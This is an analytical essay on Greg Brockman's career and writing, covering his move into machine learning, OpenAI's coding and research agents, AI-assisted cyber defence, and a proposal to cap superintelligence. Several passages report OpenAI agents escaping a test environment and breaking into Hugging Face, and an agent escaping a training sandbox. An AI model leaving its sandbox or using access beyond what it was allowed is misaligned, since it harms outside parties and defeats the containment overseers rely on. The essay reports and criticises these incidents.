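He worked through the language parts of the course OpenAI had written for its Fellows, people it trained to move into AI from other fields. He wrote and trained two language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), one with an older design and one a Transformer, the design GPT models use. He read papers line by line until he had absorbed them. It was slow and he didn't enjoy it much, but this time he had expected to feel like a beginner. He also credits his new partner, who made him feel that failing was all right and put up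 with his studying through their first holiday season together.

Then he took GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and trained it further on collections of chat messages. The model was again learning by imitation, this time from recorded conversations instead of recorded play. He wrote simple code to produce replies, and it worked, but long replies were painfully slow to appear.

This is because GPT-1 writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates a set of numbers for every token, which the model uses to relate the latest token to the earlier ones. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again. The simplest program sends the entire text through the model every time. For a reply of 100 tokens, it processes one token, then two, then three, and so on up to 100, for a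 total of 5,050, not counting the message it is replying to.

Nearly all of this work is repetition. In GPT-1 the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change when the text gets longer. The program can store them in the memory of the GPU, the chip that runs the model, and process each new token only once. This reduces the number of times it processes a token from 5,050 to 100. The model still has to compare each new token with all the stored ones, but long replies become much faster.

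Brockman had been too timid on Dota to make big changes to other people's machine learning code. This time, he writes, "my frustration overwhelmed my fear", and he added the cache.

A cache of this kind is easy to describe, but adding one requires changes throughout the program. Every layer has to output its numbers for storage and take them as input at the next step. The model now receives one token at a time, so the code that tracks each token's position in the text has to start counting from the right place. The loop that picks the tokens has to pass the stored numbers from one step to the next. To make these changes, a programmer has to know the inputs and outputs of each part of the model. Brockman started over several times, when his changes grew more complicated than he could hold in his head. After a few days it worked, and he realised that he understood how the whole model fitted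 together, down to how its parameter names were organised.

The exercise also suits a beginner because it has a right answer, though Brockman doesn't mention this. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the model should give the same predictions with the cache as without it, so the programmer can check the code by comparing them. His behavioural cloning project had no such test, so when the bot played badly, the cause could have been the method, a bug or a mix-up with last week's results.

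After the three months, Brockman started a real project, with Pachocki and Sutskever as advisers. The early results were exciting enough that Pachocki and Sidor joined the project full-time. By July 2019 he was coding for about 75% of his usual hours and described himself as competent but far from mastery.

### Who can follow him

Brockman says his biggest obstacle was his unwillingness to be a beginner again. He says good programmers can make the same move in a few months if they know some linear algebra and probability, or are willing to learn them. He had wrongly thought he was an exception, and he tells readers that they probably aren't exceptions either.

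Brockman's own case is weak support for this, because few programmers can take three months off from their usual work at full pay, follow a course their own company wrote and then ask Ilya Sutskever for advice. The people in OpenAI's training programmes are better evidence, but OpenAI had selected them. He concedes that at some point a learner needs experts nearby, and suggests applying to OpenAI.

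Three years later he was more cautious. In *It's time to become an ML engineer* (2022), he reports "about a 50-50 success rate" among the engineers he has seen enter the field. The figure is rough because he doesn't define success, but it is lower than a reader of the 2019 post would have expected.

He writes that "technical humility" separates the two halves. Many intuitions from other kinds of software are wrong in machine learning. The engineers who succeed are happy to find out they were mistaken and don't mind not knowing something. When others resist their solution, they hold back until they have learned enough to be sure it suits the field. This is sensible advice, and it also describes what Brockman had found so hard in 2017.

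The main claim of the 2022 post is more ambitious. Brockman writes that "great engineers are able to contribute at the same level as great researchers". He argues that AI had recently become useful, with systems such as GPT-3 for text, Codex for code and DALL-E 2 for pictures, and that progress came from training models with unprecedented computing power. The makers of each large model studied its new behaviour and used what they learned to build the next one. Each round of this work depended on people who could make a great many computers work together, write software that was extremely fast in some places and flexible in others, and get the finished model to customers quickly. He says that engineers with no machine learning background could contribute from their first day, though they would have more impact as they learned.

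The post is also a job advertisement. It ends with Brockman's email address and a request for evidence of "exceptional accomplishment in software engineering". At a conference, Brockman's interviewer mentioned a friend who had read the post, written to Brockman and got a job at OpenAI (AI Engineer, 2025).

Brockman had spent 2020 on the last of those engineering tasks, making models answer customers quickly, which was also the purpose of his cache. OpenAI had GPT-3 and needed a product to keep raising money. He said on Cheeky Pint that the team listed about a hundred possible products. A medical one, for example, would have meant hiring doctors, selling to hospitals and giving up on the "general" in AGI. Somebody then suggested letting other programmers connect to the model and find uses for it. Brockman called this probably the hardest project he had ever done, because it "felt totally doomed".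 A colleague couldn't imagine anyone paying for the model's output, and Brockman thought the colleague might be right. He believes the first paying customer was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game.

This complicates his argument a little. Good engineering made GPT-3 fast enough to sell, but he also says that businesses couldn't rely on such models until GPT-4 and better post-training methods. Those advances took research as well as engineering.

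### Equal partners?

In his 2025 talk Brockman said that the claim about engineers was, if anything, "even more true" than in 2022. When he helped start OpenAI, he had expected researchers with doctorates to come up with ideas and test them. By 2025 a single project might involve a hundred thousand GPUs. His favourite precedent was AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky had written very fast code for running such networks on GPUs, and others in the lab felt sorry for him because he was using it on an unimportant set of pictures. Sutskever saw that they should apply it to ImageNet, the large collection used in the contest, but the idea would not have succeeded without Krizhevsky's code.

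But Brockman also described in the talk how badly the two groups could get on. Engineers divide a system into parts with agreed interfaces. As long as a part behaves as agreed, nobody else needs to know how it works. Researchers have good reason not to trust this. A bug in an ordinary program often causes an error message, but one in a training system may only make the model slightly worse, with no sign of where the fault is. So researchers feel responsible for understanding the whole system.

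On one early project, the engineers wrote code and the researchers argued with them about every line. Brockman took over the engineering and started proposing about five ideas at a time. A researcher would tell him that four were bad, and he would say "Great", since that was all he wanted to know.

It was a clever solution, but the researcher had the final say. He or she rejected four ideas, and the engineer was grateful. Brockman asks engineers for humility in both the 2022 post and the talk, but never asks researchers to be equally humble about engineering. This is defensible, because a newcomer to a field should usually listen first. Still, it gives engineers less authority than researchers, even though they can contribute as much, at least until they have learned the researchers' subject. His interviewer had also brought up pay, remarking that engineers see researchers "making millions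 of dollars" and wonder how they can contribute as much. Brockman answered the question about contribution but didn't discuss pay.

Colleagues describe a similar division at the top. Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 (The American Bazaar, 2026). According to Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, he called Brockman and Sutskever the "main leaders" of the early lab. He described Brockman as the "engineering workhorse" who pushed to build the large systems that would train the AI, and Sutskever as the "scientific visionary". Achiam works for OpenAI, a defendant in the case, so he had little reason to be unkind, but his description fits what Brockman wrote about himself years before the lawsuit. If anything, it gives Brockman more credit for scaling up than he claimed, since he wrote that Pachocki and Sidor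 built Rapid while he connected it to the game.

According to TIME's 2023 profile, Brockman worked 60 to 100 hours a week and spent about 80% of that time coding. Former colleagues called him the hardest-working person at the company. He told the magazine that even a programmer who does the work of ten only doubles the output of a ten-person team, and that he wanted to multiply the whole company's output by ten. That would require changing how other people work, which creates a risk of the "sparse micromanagement" he warned against in 2014.

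Calvin French-Owen, an engineer in a less senior role, worked at OpenAI for just over a year while it grew from 1,000 people to 3,000. He published his impressions when he left in 2025, and *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes them at length. He compared OpenAI in its early days to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and described it as a group of "scientists and tinkerers". He placed the training of large models on a spectrum from "experimentation" to "engineering". Most ideas begin as small experiments, the promising ones go into a bigger run, and the biggest runs mainly involve making an enormous number of computers work together.

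That supports Brockman's argument, but the code suggests a less complete partnership. French-Owen found libraries by Google veterans, built to serve huge numbers of users, beside throwaway notebooks by new PhDs, and nobody enforced a common style. *Calvin's reflections on OpenAI* reproduces another passage, in which he compared OpenAI to early Meta, with a hugely popular app and "nascent infra", meaning immature underlying systems. He added that many of its engineers had come from Meta and that most of those working on infrastructure were strong. He arrived well after Brockman's two posts, at a far larger company, so he can't tell us what the lab was like in 2019. But a company that had always treated engineering as half of its work might have had more mature systems by then, even allowing for the sudden success of ChatGPT.

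### When agents write the code

Both posts assume that people write the software. In 2025 Brockman said that Codex, by then the name of OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a low double-digit percentage of the company's code changes entirely by itself. A year later OpenAI was using agents throughout its research. According to its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, agents in mid-August did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in the research organisation. The report counts everyone in that organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, so its statistics no longer separate engineers from researchers.

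The company followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

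Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. Brockman's cache was inference code, and so was much of what he worked on in 2020. The comparison is limited, because an agent from 2026 could almost certainly add a cache to GPT-1, which is tiny by current standards. But OpenAI still needed good engineers for the hard version of that job.

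Coming up with ideas, traditionally the researcher's job, looked no safer. The Rundown AI reports that the people OpenAI interviewed complained of agents' poor research judgment and of "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas. Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, has misgivings about the speed of these changes. In September he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

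Brockman's advice has probably become easier for programmers to follow. Much of his misery in 2017 came from small practical problems, and OpenAI says its agents are especially good at fixing problems with its research infrastructure. In 2026, fewer researchers came to the office hours that several teams held to help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A beginner no longer has to wait until they feel ready to bother an expert, as Brockman did for three months.

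It may be harder to learn as much today. Brockman came to understand GPT-1 because he had to take it apart to get faster replies. Now he could ask an agent to write the cache and get those replies without understanding the model. He would need that understanding later, because an agent can also introduce bugs that make a model slightly worse without producing an error message. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and people can only intervene usefully if they know roughly what the code should do.

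## The 2026 return to blogging: computer security and Brockman's present view of AGI

Brockman published nothing on his blog for four years after his 2022 appeal to engineers. In that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT, its board fired Altman and then reinstated him, and Brockman went on leave.

Brockman misjudged ChatGPT before it came out. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and he told Stratechery that the older model behind ChatGPT looked so bad by comparison that he couldn't imagine anyone wanting to use it. OpenAI was paying about 200 people to test it. He saw the launch that November mainly as practice at serving a language model to the public before GPT-4's release in March. Demand then broke every system the company had, and even the login page became a bottleneck.

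A year later the board fired Altman and removed Brockman as a director, though both men were back within days. Brockman now blames "interpersonal tensions" that the company hadn't dealt with early enough, but he doesn't say whose. According to a book cited in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025), Sutskever had sent the board a document about Brockman's "alleged bullying". OpenAI told Goldman the claims were untrue. Brockman went on leave in August 2024. News reports linked the leave to his demanding style, while OpenAI said it was his own decision. He returned that November to lead a new group that supplies the computing power for training and running models, and by August 2026 he also oversaw OpenAI's most profitable products.

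Brockman published *The Defender's Window* on 16 August 2026 and doesn't seem to have posted on the blog since. His next major statement, a proposal he wrote with Altman in November, appeared on OpenAI's website.

### A short lead over attackers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, calls this a preview of what ordinary attackers will soon be able to do. AI makes it easier to find and exploit old weaknesses, such as bugs deep in a program or forgotten access permissions. The same AI can help system owners find and fix those weaknesses, if they get to them before attackers do.

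OpenAI released its strongest security capabilities only to trusted defenders, which gives them a head start. But Brockman puts other companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only a few months behind. That lag is the "window". He expected the next such model at the end of August and thought it would make the threat considerably worse. He didn't name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* pointed out that his link led to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Zhipu.

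OpenAI's follow-up, *The defender’s window is closing*, adds a second advantage, which is that defenders can give an agent direct access to their own code. This advantage doesn't end when open-weight models catch up, though it is smaller where attackers can read the code too, as with open-source software.

Brockman hopes AI will eventually give defenders a lasting advantage. OpenAI is training models to write "superhumanly secure code", and he thinks their skill at mathematics could make formal verification practical. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which has been too laborious for most software. Such a proof would rule out many bugs, but it would not protect a company whose employee gives away a password or whose specification is wrong.

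A head start is useful only to defenders who can act on it. Brockman told Stratechery that in security "offense is a technology problem, defense is a political problem". An attacker can simply use a tool, while a defender has to persuade executives and keep the business running. OpenAI's access restrictions also shut some defenders out. Shontell (2026) asked Brockman in *What it’s like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup* what had surprised him most about the Hugging Face incident, and he said it stood out that the defenders hadn't been able to use OpenAI's model. By September he had conceded that the instinct to restrict access had slowed defenders down.

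### Thirteen problems on a small website

After the incident, Brockman asked ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, to check the security of his personal website. The site consists of fixed pages with no accounts or payments, so he expected little to go wrong. The agent found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. He hadn't set up the records that stop other people from forging email in his name. The site used an insecure version of jQuery, a common library of web code, and traffic between two of the companies that delivered the site was unencrypted.

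He then told the agent to fix everything, which took about an hour. The agent opened the control panel in his browser and changed the settings, removed jQuery, moved the site to a different host and began introducing the email protection in stages. Brockman was only vaguely familiar with many of these settings and wouldn't have known the right values.

Ordinary scanning tools have long been able to detect an outdated library or missing email protection. The repair is more impressive than the discovery, because owners often leave such chores undone for years. But this was an easy case, because nobody loses money if Brockman's website goes down for an afternoon. A hospital can't let an agent move its records to a new host after only an hour's work. Brockman also admits that many of the 13 problems probably couldn't be exploited on their own, though he could imagine an attacker combining them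 with others.

Judging which problems matter is harder than listing them. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* quotes Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program cURL, who considers language models very good at finding bugs but "not super good" at assessing how serious they are. OpenAI's experience partly supports his view. When the company later searched its own systems, 37% of the agents' findings were duplicates, and the agents' early severity ratings were too broad. Only 19.5% of findings could be reproduced on running software, though some of the rest may have been real because the test setup was sometimes at fault. The agents became much more reliable once they had to demonstrate a problem, with a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this check.

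### The advice, and who sells the tools

Brockman describes four parts of OpenAI's own defence:

- Codex checks changes to the code and helps to fix flaws before release.
- Models sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, and people keep the decisions with the greatest consequences.
- Models continually look for routes an attacker could take, such as an account with more access than it needs.
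- Engineers maintain the traditional protections, so that several independent ones would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe.

His ten recommendations for other organisations follow the same approach. He says leaders should commit people and money and rehearse an attack. The security team should get an agent immediately, without waiting for the rest of the company, and teach it the organisation's standards. It should first examine systems that are exposed to the internet, handle logins or hold sensitive data, then work through the backlog of known problems. Agents should also review new code, write fixes and test them. Brockman wants teams to automate alert handling gradually, starting with an agent that can only read old alerts and recommend responses. They should also arrange AI help for investigating a break-in before one happens, and set aside time for experiments.

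Gizmodo found it unsurprising that Brockman, whose company sells AI, advised everyone to buy more of it. It noted that AI companies depend on hype to raise money, but conceded that he might be right. Its summary was unfair in one respect. It said Brockman told teams to let agents write fixes "rather than wait for human review", but he tells them to keep human review for consequential changes.

Brockman anticipated the objection, writing that there are "plenty of competitors in the ecosystem to evaluate" and that the choice of tool matters less than getting a capable one to defenders quickly. Still, every product he recommends by name is OpenAI's, and his advice on investigating break-ins is to apply for access to one of its restricted models. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. None of this makes the advice wrong, and much of it, such as rehearsing an attack or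 limiting what each account can do, requires no AI.

The larger gap is that his readers need engineers to follow it. A water utility with one overworked technician can't run a week of experiments. The August open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, deals with this better. Its supporters ask governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, and ask AI companies to provide funding, training and practical help along with access to models. They ask much less of AI companies as a possible source of attacks. They ask for traceable agents and better monitoring, but for nothing specific about containing models during tests, which is where the Hugging Face incident began.

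### "We underestimated"

In the most important sentence of his post, Brockman admits that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", and says OpenAI was tightening its safety requirements as a result. He had been less direct in July, when he told Shontell that the incident mattered less than the models' general level of capability.

The mistake is serious because a lab decides how securely to contain a model by estimating what the model can do. It also shows a limit of iterative deployment, the policy of learning from successive releases that Brockman had called OpenAI's most important decision. That policy helps with failures that appear after release, but this harm reached another company during testing.

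Brockman doesn't explain which assessment was wrong or who made it. The day after his post, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and other news articles relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 added in *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026) that OpenAI had reportedly divided the team's work by subject, including biology and cybersecurity, among existing teams at the end of July, and that the team's head was to study self-improving AI. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who resigned in 2024, accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of eye-catching products. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

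The Next Web treated the disbanding as fact and noted that the admission came after it, but acknowledged that this order didn't prove a connection. The reorganisation can't have caused this mistake, because OpenAI disclosed the break-in before the end of July. If anything, the mistake shows that having a dedicated team was not enough. But assessors are easier to overrule or leave out of a decision once they work inside the teams that build the product. The Next Web asked who now makes the estimates and whether that person can stop a launch. Those questions would matter even if OpenAI is right that the team remains.

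In September, Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman more bluntly why OpenAI hadn't done all this before. OpenAI had announced its programme of restricted access for defenders in February, so it knew what was coming, yet it apparently hadn't used its models to check its own test environment.

Brockman answered that there had been a sandbox, a closed environment for running the agents, and that early in the year some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a much more secure one. He didn't explain why this hadn't prevented the incident. He also argued that an earlier effort would have achieved much less because the models were weaker then. This is his least convincing reply, because models good enough to get out of the sandbox could probably have helped find its weaknesses beforehand.

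He was more convincing about what OpenAI had done since. It had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and set its new model, Astra, to look for flaws in the company's running systems. OpenAI's follow-up describes a sprint in which more than 250 people closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. This supports Brockman's claim that every company has serious flaws hidden in old systems, but it also supports the interviewer's point, because OpenAI could have fixed issues that people were able to close in a day without waiting for an emergency.

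### "The AGI era"

In the same interview, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now". He thought the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said that OpenAI's founders had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened like that.

His forecasts had moved in this direction for about a year. In October 2025 he called AGI a "continuous process", as Goldman reported. In spring 2026 he said that the debate over how far text models could go was settled and that they would reach AGI, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He expected AGI "within the next couple years", according to a transcript of the podcast on Versolexis. Its abilities would still be uneven, but it would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Around Astra's release he suggested that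 people might look back in two years and find that AGI had already arrived, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI承认：为了AGI安全，推迟最新模型，赚钱也得让路*. He added that judgment and taste still required people.

The models had improved enormously, but Brockman was also using easier tests. In 2019 he and Sutskever had defined AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, which includes nursing and plumbing. Computer tasks are a smaller set, and "most people's threshold" is a matter of opinion. He told Stratechery that a "real AI" can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. He didn't care whether it did so by changing its network or writing notes to itself, and was surprised by how well notes had worked. A system could pass this test and still be unable to do most of the world's paid work.

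He said that OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements", has standards for each, and wants to advance them together. Alignment means that a system pursues the aims its developers intend. He thought that safety, security and alignment were replacing capability as the main constraint on development. He was especially hopeful about monitorability, people's ability to follow what a model is doing.

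Brockman explained that many of the written instructions OpenAI had prepared for its agents now made Astra perform worse, and compared them to training wheels. The interviewer saw a contradiction and asked whether removing rules as models improve would leave the models beyond control. Brockman replied that OpenAI was raising its standards and proceeding step by step. A better answer would have separated instructions on how to do a job well from limits on what an agent can access. A capable model may need fewer instructions, but the Hugging Face incident suggests that it needs stricter limits.

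Brockman had given a more useful example earlier in the interview. With a month left before a deadline on OpenAI's own chip, the engineers let a model keep improving the design without stopping to study its changes, because they had designed the chip so that they could check the results. His principle is that people may leave some of an AI's work unread if they have other ways to verify it, but must remain accountable for the outcome. This suits chips well but is harder to apply to a company's security, where nobody can list everything that ought not to happen.

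### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman went further and proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that AI companies agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They want to keep building smarter AI but restrict how capable it becomes relative to people. They would rather give up superintelligence altogether than let it take away people's control of their future.

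Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a company must show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system that is vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control".

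They suggest perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", as a common measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text. Perplexity is one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance scores 5, so lower is better.

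Perplexity lets companies compare models on the same text, but it doesn't directly measure how far a model exceeds people at anything. It's also unclear whether OpenAI could have anticipated the Hugging Face incident from its models' perplexity. The company had underestimated what its models could do to real computer systems, and further training or better tools can improve a model's hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

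Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They offer some evidence that they are serious by noting that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. They argue that only shared rules can stop careful companies from falling behind. Brockman's political giving fits poorly with this position. In 2025 he gave millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a campaign group that, according to Goldman, backs candidates who favour deregulation and faster deployment of AI. He could consistently prefer an agreement among companies to government regulation, but someone would still have to enforce that agreement.

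The proposal revives the central argument of *The OpenAI Mission*, that the world should deal with the risks of AGI before anyone creates it. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever had a single deadline in mind. Brockman now thinks AGI arrives gradually, which leaves no single deadline, so a series of thresholds is a sensible replacement.

In 2019 they gave Internet security as an example of something hard to add later. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman asks every organisation to add it anyway, within months, and believes AI can make the Internet more secure than it has ever been. If he is right, repairing old software will become much cheaper than it was in 2019. Using AI to add safety later is riskier when the system being repaired is itself an AI. A company can test an agent's repair to a website before using it, but if people can no longer follow what an advanced model is doing, they will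 have trouble judging whether another model has made it safe.
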